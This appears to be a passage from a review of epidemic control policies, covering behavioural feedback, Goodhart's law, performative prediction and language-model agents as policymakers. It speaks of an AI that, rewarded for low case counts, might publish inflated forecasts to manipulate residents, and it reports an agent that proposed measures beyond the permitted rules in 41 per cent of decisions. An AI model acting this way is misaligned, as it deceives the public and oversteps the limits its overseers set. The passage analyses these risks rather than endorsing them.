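The largest 2.5 per cent of outbreaks were much worse under adaptive control, infecting more farms and lasting longer. About 1 outbreak in 1,000 was still going after a year under fixed control, compared with between 12 and 20 in 1,000 under adaptive control. Adaptive control added decision time to delays that were already long. In the model's default settings, reporting took 15 days for the first infected farm and 8 days for each later one, and a vaccine took 11 days to protect a herd. Cutting decision time to one day reduced the number of infected farms in the largest outbreaks, but fixed control still did better.

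Adaptive control did not save money in the small outbreaks either. In the largest outbreaks that ended within a year, it was cheaper if farmers could keep recovered animals, partly because it culled fewer animals, but more expensive if all infected animals had to be culled. Leaving out the outbreaks that lasted longer than a year favoured adaptive control, because more outbreaks lasted that long under it.

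The adaptive version in this study could add vaccination later than the fixed version but never earlier. The comparison therefore shows the harm done by waiting, but little about how much a controller could gain by adjusting measures already in force. Smith and colleagues think adaptive control may still suit slower diseases such as bovine tuberculosis, or regions where large outbreaks are unlikely. They warn against treating their results as policy recommendations.

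### Plans that fail when they start a week late

A plan fixed in advance can also fail badly, as Morris, Rossine and colleagues showed in *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control* (2020). They assumed that a society can tolerate restrictions only for a limited time, and looked for the intervention that would minimize the peak number of infected people. The best one first holds infections steady by keeping R at one while immunity builds up, then stops all transmission for the remaining time.

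With R₀ at 3, an infectious period of 14 days and restrictions lasting 28 days, the best intervention cut the peak share of the population infected at once from about 30 per cent to under 15 per cent. Restrictions held at one well-chosen level did nearly as well, and stopping all transmission for 28 days kept the peak well under 20 per cent. So a government would gain little from continuously adjusting its restrictions during the four weeks.

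All these plans had to begin at the right time. Morris and colleagues found that starting a week late left the peak barely lower than with no intervention. With their settings, about a quarter of the population is already infected by then. The best starting date falls while infections are still growing fast, because the plan lets some people catch the disease early so that fewer are infected at the peak. Starting a week early also raises the peak, but by less. The second wave then comes later and grows more slowly, which leaves time to correct the mistake.

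In practice, the timing may be off by more than a week. *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data* reports simulations of Covid-19 in which an algorithm chose when to start and end lockdowns. Because of under-reporting and delays, the algorithm started lockdowns two to four weeks later than it would have with perfect data, but lifted them less than a week late. Better optimisation did not remove the problem.

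Morris and colleagues conclude that "Naive optimization is dangerous" and recommend strong, early and preferably sustained measures. They also tested a mild restriction that cuts R₀ by a quarter throughout the epidemic. It added little to a perfectly timed intervention but greatly reduced the harm from a late one. With their settings, the restriction lengthens the initial doubling time from about 4.9 to 7.8 days, so a week's error in timing matters less.

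### Simulations in which feedback helped

Di Lauro, Kiss and colleagues (2020), in *Covid-19 and Flattening the Curve*, argue for combining a plan with feedback. Their plan is the mildest constant restriction that keeps infections within hospital capacity. A simple rule then tightens or loosens the restriction when infections depart from the planned path.

Di Lauro and colleagues tested the controller on a simulated network of 16,000 people, modelled on Codogno, a town in northern Italy that Covid-19 hit early. The controller relied on a much simpler model than the simulation, received noisy data and could choose among only five levels of restriction. The tests combined average reporting delays of 3, 7 or 20 days with policy changes every 1, 7 or 15 days. Compared with no intervention, the controller reduced deaths by 63 per cent in the best combination and 32 per cent in the worst. Longer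 delays had little effect on the average result but made results vary more from run to run. They therefore consider the controller unreliable for any single outbreak when data are late.

The reduction in deaths shows that the controller was better than doing nothing, but not that it was better than the best constant restriction, which is the comparison Pugliese Carratelli and colleagues made.

*Reverse Engineering the Reproduction Number* (She, Smith and colleagues, 2023) provides a test closer to real events, using Covid-19 testing at Purdue University and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. In autumn 2020, Illinois tested everyone on campus about twice a week and isolated those who tested positive. The paper's estimate is that this lowered the reproduction number, R, from about 2.8 to 1.1, assuming everyone who tested positive isolated.

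She and colleagues reconstructed the Illinois epidemic from its data and simulated a different policy. Every two weeks, their controller estimated R and chose the testing rate that should bring R to 0.95. Both this policy and the university's led to about 6,300 cases, but the controller used 14 tests per person over the term instead of 16. It tested less for most of the term and more in October, when the football season brought students together at parties. She and colleagues acknowledge that changing the testing rate frequently may be impractical and that the controller could call for more tests than laboratories can process.

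Feedback also has more general arguments in its favour. Van Heusden, Stewart and colleagues (2023), in *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions*, point out that governments repeatedly brought Covid-19 waves down by responding to cases and hospital admissions, which avoided the worst outcomes in many places. Beregi and Parag argue that policies with preset dates or thresholds often keep restrictions in place longer, which adds to their cost.

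### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different policies against different alternatives.

| Study | What the policy responds to | What it is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Pugliese Carratelli and colleagues | The number of people infected | Every other possible policy |
| Smith and colleagues | A rise in newly reported farms | All measures at the first report |
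| Morris and colleagues | A planned starting date | The same plan a week early or late, and no intervention |
| Di Lauro and colleagues | The gap between planned and measured infections | No intervention, and a 60-day lockdown |
| She and colleagues | The estimated value of R | Testing everyone twice a week |

The harm from illness and the cost of testing explain much of the difference. The argument for a constant level holds only if the harm from illness grows in proportion to infections, which is no longer true when hospitals fill up. In the Codogno simulation, the risk of death rose once infections exceeded hospital capacity, so there was a reason to keep infections below that level. At Illinois, the cost of testing depended on the size of the campus rather than the number infected, which also favours feedback.

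The best constant level in the analysis by Pugliese Carratelli and colleagues also depends on knowing R₀ and the effect of every measure, neither of which changes. The only uncertainty comes from chance infections and recoveries. *Network Epidemic Control via Model Predictive Control* (2026), by contrast, argues that governments have to revise their plans as data arrive, because transmission is uncertain and changes with the seasons, people's behaviour and new variants. The football season at Illinois was one such change. A constant testing rate high enough for October would have been higher than necessary in other months.

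How much a government can gain from waiting depends on timing. Foot-and-mouth disease spreads fast and reports arrive late, so by the time there is evidence that an outbreak is growing, the outbreak is already harder to stop. The condition on loop delay also suggests that waiting helps less when a disease spreads fast, because feedback is least reliable when infections double quickly.

A government can also keep its measures constant until its estimate of R changes. Suppose the simulated city has a testing and isolation programme that cuts transmission by 60 per cent. If R₀ is 2, as the mayor believes, R is 0.8 and infections halve in about 46 days. If a new variant has raised R₀ to 2.6, R is 1.04 and infections are 14 per cent higher after 46 days. As long as the reported share is steady, the mayor could see the difference without reacting to every weekly rise or fall. She would then know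 that the programme has to cut transmission by about 69 per cent to bring R back to 0.8. An AI running such a programme would spend most of its effort on estimating R and the effect of its measures, and would seldom change the rules.

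## How people's reactions change the system being steered

Estimating R and the effect of each measure is harder when people react to what they are told. A room heats up the same way whatever its thermostat shows, but residents who read that cases are rising may stay home before the mayor closes anything. They may also go out again when they hear the closures are working.

### A city that grows cautious on its own

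Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan tested their AI mayor in two versions of the simulated city, one of which included such reactions. In that version, they multiply transmission by 1/(1 + kC), where C is the previous day's reported cases and k is 0.0005. Caution therefore cuts transmission by a fifth at 500 cases a day and by half at 2,000.

Since R starts at 2 in this city, halving transmission brings it to 1. Residents become more careful when cases rise above 2,000 a day, which pushes R below 1, and relax when cases fall below that level, which pushes R back above 1. Leaving aside immunity and chance, cases therefore settle near 2,000 a day without any restrictions.

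Now suppose the mayor sets the restriction level at 0.25, which cuts transmission by a fifth. R drops to 0.8 and cases start to fall. But as they fall, residents grow less careful, and R climbs back towards 1. It gets there when 2 × 0.8/(1 + kC) = 1, which gives C = 1,200. In general, cases settle at

C = (R_m − 1)/k,

where R_m is the value R would have under the restrictions alone. To bring cases down to zero, the mayor needs R_m to be 1 or less, which takes a restriction level of at least 0.625, exactly as in a city without caution.

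Immunity lowers both levels over time. Once 100,000 residents are immune, which takes about eight weeks without restrictions, cases settle near 1,600 a day without restrictions and 880 with them.

The closures are preventing 800 infections a day, and lifting them would send cases back to 2,000. An official who looked only at growth might conclude that they had stopped working, because R was 1 before the closures and is 1 again a few months later. *The effectiveness of Non-pharmaceutical interventions in reducing the COVID-19 contagion*, a British modelling study, also describes R as an unreliable measure of whether restrictions succeed. Hospitals can find a higher R with fewer active cases easier to cope with than a lower R with more. To judge the closures, officials need to compare current cases with the number the city would have had without them. Nobody can observe that number, so officials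 have to estimate it from a model or a similar city.

### Plateaus and waves in Covid-19

In *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks* (2020), Weitz, Park and colleagues modelled people who become more careful as daily deaths rise. In the simplest version, daily deaths level off at R₀ − 1 times the number at which people's caution halves transmission. If R₀ is 3 and a population of ten million halves transmission at 50 deaths a day, deaths level off at 100 a day and can stay there for a long time while most people are still susceptible. Deaths also lag behind infections, so people react late. With this delay, the model produces waves, which grow larger as the average hospital stay before death increases from 7 to 28 days.

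Weitz and colleagues compared deaths with Google's mobility data in 17 US states and found that mobility rose while deaths were still rising in all but New York and Washington. This contradicts the simple model, in which people start moving around more only once deaths have peaked. They then added fatigue, which makes people return to their usual activities as deaths accumulate, and lasting precautions such as masks, which make each contact less risky. The revised model reproduced the pattern, but they present it as a proof of concept, so it shows only that fatigue could explain the data.

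Mielke, Sørensen and Wyller (2025), in *Memory Effects in Disease Modelling Through Kernel Estimates with Oscillatory Time History*, worked out when delayed caution leads to a steady level of infections and when it leads to repeating waves. With one set of illustrative parameters, infections settle if R without caution is below about 4.25 and cycle if it is higher. A stronger reaction lowers the number of infections but does not affect whether they cycle. Caution can't prevent an outbreak, because at the start there are no infections to react to, but it reduces the total number of people who catch the disease.

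Real epidemics did hover around R = 1. Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *A missing behavioural feedback in COVID-19 models*, report that R averaged 0.97 across all countries up to May 2022, and the average was between 0.9 and 1.1 in 140 of them. They attribute this to people and governments responding to risk. The average alone is weak evidence for this explanation, because R has to average close to 1 in any epidemic that lasts two years, whatever brings it down. If each round of infection takes a week, an R of 1.1 for two years would multiply weekly cases by about 20,000.

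The timing of the waves is better evidence, because countries had between three and seven peaks each, and many of these did not coincide with a new dominant variant or follow the seasons. Forecasts also improved when modellers included people's reactions. Rahmandad and colleagues added them to a basic SEIR model that ignored vaccines, variants and age, and it ranked among the best at predicting US deaths up to April 2021. *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi and colleagues, 2025) compared models across nine places during the first wave. Models that represented people's reactions explicitly often did better than those that took behaviour from data.

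Researchers still dispute how much of the slowdown governments caused. Atkeson, Kopecky and Zha (2024), in *Four Stylized Facts about COVID-19*, found that the growth rate of deaths fell quickly all over the world in the first 30 days and then fluctuated around zero. An earlier version of the paper argued that studies which ignore this pattern may exaggerate the importance of compulsory measures. This is a fair warning against crediting a lockdown with the whole fall in R. But Rahmandad and colleagues point out that a weak correlation between restrictions and outcomes does not show that restrictions are unimportant. In the simulated city, the growth rate would be zero with or without closures, but there would be 40 per cent fewer cases with them.

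Rahmandad and colleagues also argue that the choice between saving lives and protecting the economy was largely an illusion. If the residents of the simulated city were twice as responsive, with k at 0.001, cases would settle at 1,000 a day instead of 2,000. Transmission would have to fall by half in both cities, so the more responsive one would have half the cases for a similar sacrifice. This holds only if the two cities reduce transmission in similar ways, since wearing masks is a much smaller sacrifice than closing restaurants.

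### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised how economists advising governments predicted the effects of new policies. They relied on relationships, estimated from past data, between quantities such as inflation and unemployment. Lucas argued that these relationships depended on what people expected the government to do, so a change of policy would change the relationships too.

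The cautious city shows how large the error can be. A modeller who arrives when cases are steady at 2,000 a day, and does not know that residents are being cautious, will conclude that the disease has a transmission rate of 0.1 a day. Without that caution, the rate would be 0.2. The modeller then predicts that closures which cut transmission by a fifth will hold R at 0.8 until the disease is gone. The table compares that forecast with what happens, ignoring immunity and rounding cases to the nearest 50.

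| Time after the closures | Daily cases in the forecast | Actual daily cases | Actual R |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.80 |
| One month | 1,150 | 1,450 | 0.92 |
| Three months | 450 | 1,250 | 0.98 |
| Eventually | 0 | 1,200 | 1.00 |

Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, found errors of this kind in real data. They fitted four models to deaths from 19 US states and Washington, D.C., between March and July 2020. One model held transmission constant, and in the other three transmission fell as deaths rose. In all 20 places, the constant model gave a lower R₀ than the other three but predicted more infections in total. When transmission is constant, only growing immunity can end a wave, so the model attributes the decline to infections that never took place. A government that relied on it might respond too weakly at first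 and later believe that its population was better protected than it was. Pant and colleagues confirmed the errors with artificial data whose true values they knew. Their main analysis left out places where deaths plateaued, so it applies most directly to waves that clearly rose and fell.

People also changed their behaviour when a new policy arrived. *Mechanics of pandemics* (Contreras, Dönges and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten mechanisms that shape outbreaks, describes how some people vaccinated in 2021 went back to seeing as many others as before the pandemic, which partly offset the vaccine's effect on the spread. A forecast based on contact rates from before the vaccine would have missed this. Such reactions can even reverse a model's advice. Rahmandad and colleagues cite a study that repeated a well-known analysis of who in the United States should be vaccinated first to minimise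 deaths. The original analysis favoured the elderly, but with people's responses to risk included, the best choice was to start with those who had the most contacts.

Lucas's critique suggests modelling the reactions themselves, as the formula with k does, but k may also change. Suppose the closures convince residents that the danger has passed, and k falls by half to 0.00025. Cases then settle at 2,400 a day, more than the city had without closures. The closures keep cases below that earlier level only while k stays above 0.0003.

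### When a measure becomes a target

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. He was writing about the money supply, but British Covid-19 testing is a clear example. In early April 2020 the health secretary, Matt Hancock, promised 100,000 tests a day by the end of the month. On 1 May he announced that the country had carried out 122,347 in a day. About 40,000 of these were kits that the government had sent to homes or other sites and that had not yet come back to a laboratory. Until then the daily figure had shown roughly how many samples laboratories had tested. The target sped up the expansion of testing but made the figure a worse guide to how much testing was being done. The head of Britain's statistics watchdog complained that the government seemed to care more about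 producing a large number than about informing people.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell stated a similar law in the 1970s, adding that the pressure also distorts the activity being measured. England's hospitals had a target to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival. In 2006 Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described how some patients had to wait outside in ambulances until the hospital was confident of seeing them within four hours. This shortened the recorded waits but not the real ones, and the waiting ambulances could not answer other calls.

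If a pandemic controller aims for few reported cases, laboratories could meet the target by testing less, and residents who expect a positive result to close their workplace might avoid taking a test. If the share of infections that are reported falls from 30 to 20 per cent while the controller holds reported cases steady, true infections rise by half. Random surveys are harder to distort because neither laboratories nor residents decide who is sampled. It also helps if nobody's job or business depends on the result.

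### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A controller can change people's behaviour just by publishing a forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative if they influence what they predict. Some are self-fulfilling, as when a video site promotes the videos it expects people to watch. Others are self-negating, as when drivers crowd onto a road that an app recommended as empty. A forecast of high infections is usually self-negating, because it makes people careful.

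*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) credits Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt with the formal theory, which they published in 2020. Let θ be the settings of a predictive model and D(θ) the distribution of the data that people generate once the model is in use. The settings θ* are performatively stable if

θ* minimises the average loss on data from D(θ*),

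where the loss measures the size of the prediction errors. If the model's owner retrains it on the data it has helped to produce, the same model comes back.

Most owners begin with an unstable model and retrain it repeatedly. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) states the original condition under which this is sure to settle:

sensitivity × smoothness / convexity < 1.

Sensitivity is how far the data shift when the model's settings change by one unit. Smoothness limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change, and convexity is how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Retraining settles if people react weakly enough to each change in the model.

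When the forecast is a single number scored by squared error, the smoothness and convexity are equal, so only the sensitivity matters. Suppose a health ministry forecasts weekly cases, and the outcome is s + b × forecast, where s is the number of cases if the forecast were zero and b is how strongly people react to the forecast. If they react by becoming more careful, b is negative. Each week the ministry uses the latest outcome as its next forecast. The table shows two cities in which a forecast of 2,000 would be exactly right, but the ministry's first forecast is 2,100.

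| Forecast | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = −0.5, s = 3,000 | 2,100 | 1,950 | 2,025 | 1,988 | 2,006 | 1,997 |
| b = −1.5, s = 5,000 | 2,100 | 1,850 | 2,225 | 1,663 | 2,506 | 1,241 |

In the first city, each error is half the size of the previous one. In the second, each error is 1.5 times the size of the previous one, because residents overreact to each forecast and the ministry then builds their overreaction into the next forecast. Retraining settles only if b is between −1 and 1.

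*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows how to make retraining settle when reactions are stronger. The owner adds a penalty to the loss, equal to δ times the square of the forecast. This divides every new forecast by 1 + δ, so retraining settles whenever the size of b is less than 1 + δ. For the second city δ = 1 is enough, but the forecast settles at 5,000/3.5, or about 1,430, and the city then has about 2,860 cases, twice the forecast. Hardt's main result is that the penalised forecasts keep the right proportions to one another when they all provoke equally strong reactions. Correct proportions are enough for ranking videos by quality, but the forecasts would badly mislead a hospital that needs to know how many beds to prepare.

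Hardt also gives a way to calculate the stable forecast without waiting for retraining to settle. In the second city, the first three forecasts are 2,100, 1,850 and 2,225. The changes between them are −250 and +375, so b is 375/−250 = −1.5. The ministry can then work out that s is 5,000 and that the stable forecast is 5,000/2.5 = 2,000. The calculation assumes that s and b stay the same from week to week. In a growing epidemic s keeps changing, and Hardt notes that the ratio then no longer measures the reaction alone.

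Other results from 2026 relax the original condition. *Partially Performative Prediction* studies cases where only part of the data responds to the model. If 40 per cent does not respond, retraining can tolerate a sensitivity about 1.67 times as high as the original condition allows. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* proves that methods with low regret lead to performative stability without requiring reactions to be weak. A method has low regret if it does little worse over time than the best fixed choice in hindsight. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) still uses the original condition for plain retraining of a single model.

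A stable forecast is accurate, but the outcome it predicts may be bad. In the first city, 2,000 cases a week is stable even if the hospitals can cope with only 1,000. The ministry could reach 1,000 by publishing a forecast of 4,000, since 3,000 − 0.5 × 4,000 = 1,000. An AI rewarded for low case numbers might learn to do this without anyone intending it. The trick would work only until residents noticed that the forecasts were always four times the actual number. If they then stopped listening, b would fall to zero and cases would return to 3,000. The ministry would also have lost a way of warning them about the next variant.

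### When reactions help the controller and when they defeat it

Residents' caution makes the controller's mistakes less harmful. Suppose the mayor tries to cut transmission by 40 per cent but manages only 30. Without caution, cases would grow exponentially until immunity slowed them. With caution, they settle at 800 a day instead of 400. The mayor can also hold cases at 1,000 a day by cutting transmission by a quarter instead of a half, because caution already cuts it by a third at that level. Residents may also act on things that no report contains, such as a cough in the next office. This is a small example of the dispersed knowledge that the economist Friedrich Hayek thought central planners lacked. Contreras and colleagues report that voluntary precautions in the first Covid-19 wave added to the effect of compulsory ones and helped to lower and delay the peak.

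The same caution hinders a government that wants to eliminate the disease, because people become less careful as cases fall. Jadbabaie, Sarker and Shah (2023), in *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19*, fitted a simple feedback rule to US case numbers. The population behaved like a controller that responds to the current number of cases and how fast it is rising, and none of the rules fitted to the states would have brought cases to zero. Jadbabaie and colleagues suggest that people and governments also react to the total number of cases since the start, which corresponds to the accumulated error in a PID controller. If the simulated city's residents halved transmission once total cases reached 50,000 and became more careful as the total grew, R would stay below 1 from then on, because the total can't fall. Fatigue would work against this, and in Weitz and colleagues' model it grows with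 total deaths.

Success can weaken support for the measures. With 2,000 new cases a day, about 20,000 of the city's residents are infectious at any time, and someone with 100 acquaintances has an 87 per cent chance of knowing at least one of them. At 300 new cases a day, the chance falls to 26 per cent. Contreras and colleagues call this a prevention paradox, in which people take the absence of illness around them as a sign that the government overreacted. They add that short, strict lockdowns worked better than long, moderate ones because people tired of the long ones. This weakens the case for holding restrictions at one constant level, because that approach depends on people complying as well in the sixth month as in the first.

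People's reactions can also make a measure less effective than it looks. Contreras and colleagues give the example of school closures, which lead many parents to work from home, so a later order to work from home adds little. If the mayor and the residents both respond to the same late reports, their corrections add up and can overshoot. A mayor who set restrictions without allowing for the residents' reactions would make the swings worse.

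To avoid this, a controller has to measure caution separately from infections, and modellers have little practice at it. *A systematic review of COVID-19 epidemic models with endogenous human behaviour* (D'Agnese, Melegaro and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 models that include people's reactions. Two thirds treated behaviour as purely voluntary and only 24 per cent combined voluntary behaviour with compulsory measures, so most could not separate the two effects. Few used behavioural data. The November 2026 editorial *Modeling the impact of human behavior on infectious disease epidemiology* lists measuring how behaviour adapts over time as one of the field's unsolved problems. An AI could use daily phone-location data to notice within a week that people were going out more, but it would still need surveys to find out whether they were wearing masks.

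## How AI agents perform when they set the policy

An AI that detects people going out more still has to decide how to respond. Researchers have tested this step mainly with language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. The agent receives a written description of the situation and replies with a decision, such as a restriction level. A simulation then computes the consequences, and the agent receives them in the next prompt.

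### What the AI mayor was told and what it did

Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan used GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, as the mayor of their simulated city. Each week's prompt contains the latest figures and information from five earlier weeks, which a program picks at random, favouring recent ones. The researchers instruct the mayor to restrict business only "when case numbers clearly justify" it and note, for scale, that the city has 700 flu cases a week in flu season. The agent gives its decision, a sentence or two of explanation, and forecasts of cases with and without the restrictions. The city stays open for the first five weeks. In the published example from week 6, the agent sees one case, forecasts three and leaves the city open.

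The prompt may have made the epidemic look smaller than it was. It gives the average number of new cases per day, but labels this as the number of cases "on Week 5" and puts it next to a weekly figure for flu. If the city had 4,900 new cases in a week, the prompt would show 700, and an agent could easily conclude that the epidemic was no worse than flu.

Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan compared four set-ups. The first was a single agent with the basic prompt. In the second, they added a paragraph to the prompt explaining that infections lead to more infections, that growing immunity slows the spread, and that restrictions reduce it. For the version of the city where residents grow cautious as cases rise, they also told the agent that residents relax when cases fall. In the third, they asked ten copies of the agent with the basic prompt and averaged their answers, and in the fourth they did the same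 with the longer prompt. They ran each set-up ten times in each version of the city. The table compares total cases over the year with those under the single agent with the basic prompt in the same version.

| Set-up | Residents do not react | Residents grow cautious |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with the extra paragraph | About a third fewer | About a third fewer |
| Average of ten agents | About a third more | Slightly more |
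| Average of ten agents with the extra paragraph | About half as many | About a third fewer |

Agents that had read the paragraph acted earlier. In the city with cautious residents, the average reduction in transmission was much the same in all four set-ups, so better timing probably explains most of the improvement there. Voluntary caution was already holding cases down there, and averaging added little to the paragraph's benefit.

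Across all the set-ups, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan found that the restriction level changed slowly and that the best predictor of each week's level was the previous week's. In the city where residents do not react, an extra 1,000 daily cases in the latest report was associated with a restriction level about 0.07 higher, but an extra 1,000 cases in the earlier weeks in the agent's memory was associated with a level about 0.08 lower. Once cases had been high for long enough to fill that memory, the two effects roughly cancelled out. The agents therefore responded when cases rose, but their response faded if cases stayed high, whereas a thermostat keeps the heating on for as long as the room is cold.

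The study compares the agent only with other versions of itself, so it does not show how good any of them was. According to the model's equations, a mayor who set the restriction level at 0.625 in week 6 and never changed it would hold the city below one new case a day, or roughly 200 cases over the rest of the year. That policy would also keep businesses under heavy restrictions for months, which the agent was instructed to avoid. The better policy depends on how much closure one avoided case is worth, which the prompt does not specify.

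### Why asking more agents did not help

Averaging removes random errors, because some agents choose too high a level and others too low. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan suggest that averaging failed with the basic prompt because one bad answer, such as lifting every restriction, could spoil the average. This explains little, since one agent in ten can shift the average by at most 0.1, while an agent setting the policy alone would open the whole city by making the same mistake. Their second suggestion, that averaging made the policy slower to change, fits the other results better. Averaging also could not have corrected a mistake that most of the agents shared, such as waiting too long.

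*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in the beer distribution game, where human players run up large costs because they overlook beer they have ordered but not yet received. The study replaced all four players with AI agents and compared their costs with those of more than 100 students. GPT-4o mini, an older model, ran up about twice the students' costs. GPT-5 mini's costs were 33 per cent lower than the students', and those of Qwen-3 4B, a small Chinese model, were 77 per cent lower.

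Some runs were much worse than these averages. Over 30 identical games, GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in the worst one. Orders differed from run to run even when customers bought the same amount every week. The differences grew over time and were largest at the factory, which is farthest from the customers in the chain. Long and colleagues then asked Qwen-3 4B for each order 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer, but the orders stayed just as erratic. They concluded that the model had no stable ordering policy.

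More information did not always help either. Costs fell for all the models tested when every agent could see what customers were buying that week. But the more advanced models did worse when they also received five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan's paragraph may have worked because it explained how an epidemic responds to restrictions, rather than giving more figures.

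Two other measures made the agents more reliable:

- **A spending limit.** No agent could order more than its budget allowed. This cut GPT-5 mini's average costs by 25 per cent, mainly by preventing panic orders when stocks ran out.
- **Further training.** Long and colleagues let Qwen-3 4B play many simulated games and reinforced the decisions that led to lower costs, a method called reinforcement learning. Its average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and its worst from 2,847 to 1,353.

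The training worked well when all four agents shared one model that learned from every position in the chain. When each agent had its own model and learned only from its own costs, the extreme orders remained.

A city could cap how far the AI may change restrictions in one week, much like a spending limit. The cap would prevent erratic swings, but it would also slow down a lockdown when the epidemic was growing fast.

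### Newer models and false alarms

Newer models still make some of the same mistakes. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, added a port and a typhoon to the beer game and tested two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Beer passes from the factory through the port to an importer, then to the wholesaler and the retailer. On day 11, all four companies learn that the port has a 50 per cent chance of closing for three days from day 17. On day 15, an update either raises the chance to 70 per cent or lowers it to 30.

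A closure would reduce the importer's supply by about 12 units, so if the chance of a closure is 50 per cent, the expected loss is 6 units. In simulations with simple ordering rules, the best response was for the importer alone to stock up by half the expected loss, or 3 units. This cut total costs by only about 1 per cent. The table shows how the AI agents performed.

| Model | Cost in normal weather, compared with a simple rule | Extra orders, as a multiple of a rule that covers the expected loss | Effect of the warnings on average cost |
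|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 4% higher | 0.9 | 3% higher |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 16% higher | 1.8 | 4% higher |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% higher | 3.3 | 7% higher |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77% higher | 2.4 | 16% higher |

The simple rule orders enough beer each day to bring the total in stock and on order up to a fixed level. All four models beat a rule that imitates human players, but none matched the simple rule. The figures for extra orders come from runs with an update that the storm was heading for the port. The cost increases for the two OpenAI models were small enough to be due to chance.

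The warnings did not help on average, even when the port closed. Retailers and wholesalers stocked up too, and in the Sonnet chain this ran down the importer's stock just before its supply stopped. Sonnet also took account of at most 27 per cent of the beer already on order, compared with 34 per cent for the people in Sterman's experiments. Joo and colleagues ran the models at a low reasoning effort and on only ten sequences of customer demand. More reasoning might improve the results, and so might a prompt that added up each company's stock and outstanding orders.

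A health ministry faces a similar choice when it hears of a variant that might spread. Acting too late does more harm in an epidemic than in a beer business, so a response that was excessive for the importer might be reasonable for the ministry. But if the AI tightened restrictions at every uncertain warning, residents might stop complying before a dangerous variant arrived.

### Comparisons with what governments did

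Two 2026 studies compare AI policies with the decisions that US states made during Covid-19. In *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave each state an agent that controlled when travellers could enter, but not the total number. For example, if 80,000 people were due to arrive from another state over eight weeks, the agent could admit 5,000 in the first week and 15,000 in the fourth. The agents exchanged forecasts and plans before they decided.

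Shi and colleagues simulated the results with an epidemic model fitted to data from April to December 2020. In five states, the agents' schedules led to 25.7 per cent fewer infections and 34.0 per cent fewer deaths than the real policies. The paper's abstract gives different totals, 39.0 and 27.0 per cent, but does not list the states they cover. A travel rule designed by experts improved on the real policies by less than the agents did, and random schedules did worse than the real policies. R was lower under the agents but stayed above one, so the epidemic kept growing, though more slowly.

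The agents could also restrict travel, with mixed results. Each agent could halve arrivals from one state for two weeks, and the travellers it turned away went elsewhere. Infections fell by more than half in Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas, but rose by more than 10 per cent in Arizona and Virginia. When every agent restricted the same state, travellers were no longer diverted because they had nowhere else to go, but the agents did not always agree. In two rounds, for instance, only some of them restricted travel from Texas.

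The estimated gains from rescheduling travel are probably too high. The agents received the average number of arrivals for the coming weeks, calculated from later records that no government had in 2020. The largest reduction in infections in a single state was 63.7 per cent. The schedules did not affect how people infected others within a state, so a reduction that large is plausible only if travellers caused much of the spread, and their share of it was an estimate from the simulator.

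Memon, Su and colleagues (2026), in *EpiWorld*, gave a language model a way to try out its proposals first. They trained a neural network on past epidemics to predict cases, hospital admissions and deaths under a given set of measures. This network is the system's world model. The language model also has three aids:

- rules drawn from the guidance of public health bodies, which set out the permitted measures
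- standard methods for estimating quantities such as R and the severity of the disease
- a store of lessons from earlier simulations, which adjust those estimates for places with similar populations and health care

Memon and colleagues trained the world model on US state data from December 2020 to September 2021, when the Alpha and Delta variants were spreading. They tested the policies on the Omicron wave of early 2022. In the world model, the full system would have led to 59.3 per cent fewer hospital admissions over eight weeks than the measures states actually took. Without the lessons and estimation tools, the reduction was 46.0 per cent. The best competing method, which used reinforcement learning and no language model, reduced admissions by 37.5 per cent in the same world model.

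The paper's abstract also reports an average reduction in admissions of about 16 per cent across six language models. This is a different kind of figure, based on artificial Covid-19 data, and shows how much each model improved when it had the lessons and tools. With them, GPT-4o's policies led to 29.8 per cent fewer admissions, but GPT-5's led to only 1.3 per cent fewer. Even with the lessons, GPT-5's policies led to twice as many admissions as those of Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller and older model. The score counts only admissions, so a model can do well by proposing stricter restrictions, and the ranking does not show which model best balanced the two.

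In a separate test, Memon and colleagues controlled for strictness by replacing the language model with a fixed rule that used the same estimates and imposed restrictions of almost the same average strength. The rule cut admissions by 21.4 per cent, compared with 36.5 per cent for the language model without lessons and 39.3 per cent with them. The language model's advantage therefore came from choosing when and where to act. This agrees with the result for the city of cautious residents, where better timing reduced cases without stricter measures on average.

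The language model went beyond the measures that the rules permitted in 41 per cent of 2,640 decisions based on the real US data. In nearly all of these cases, it proposed keeping masks and testing in place while a wave was fading, which was a small burden. About 2 per cent of all decisions broke the rules in ways that Memon and colleagues considered unsafe, and the system referred these to a person for approval.

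### Policies that exploit the simulator's errors

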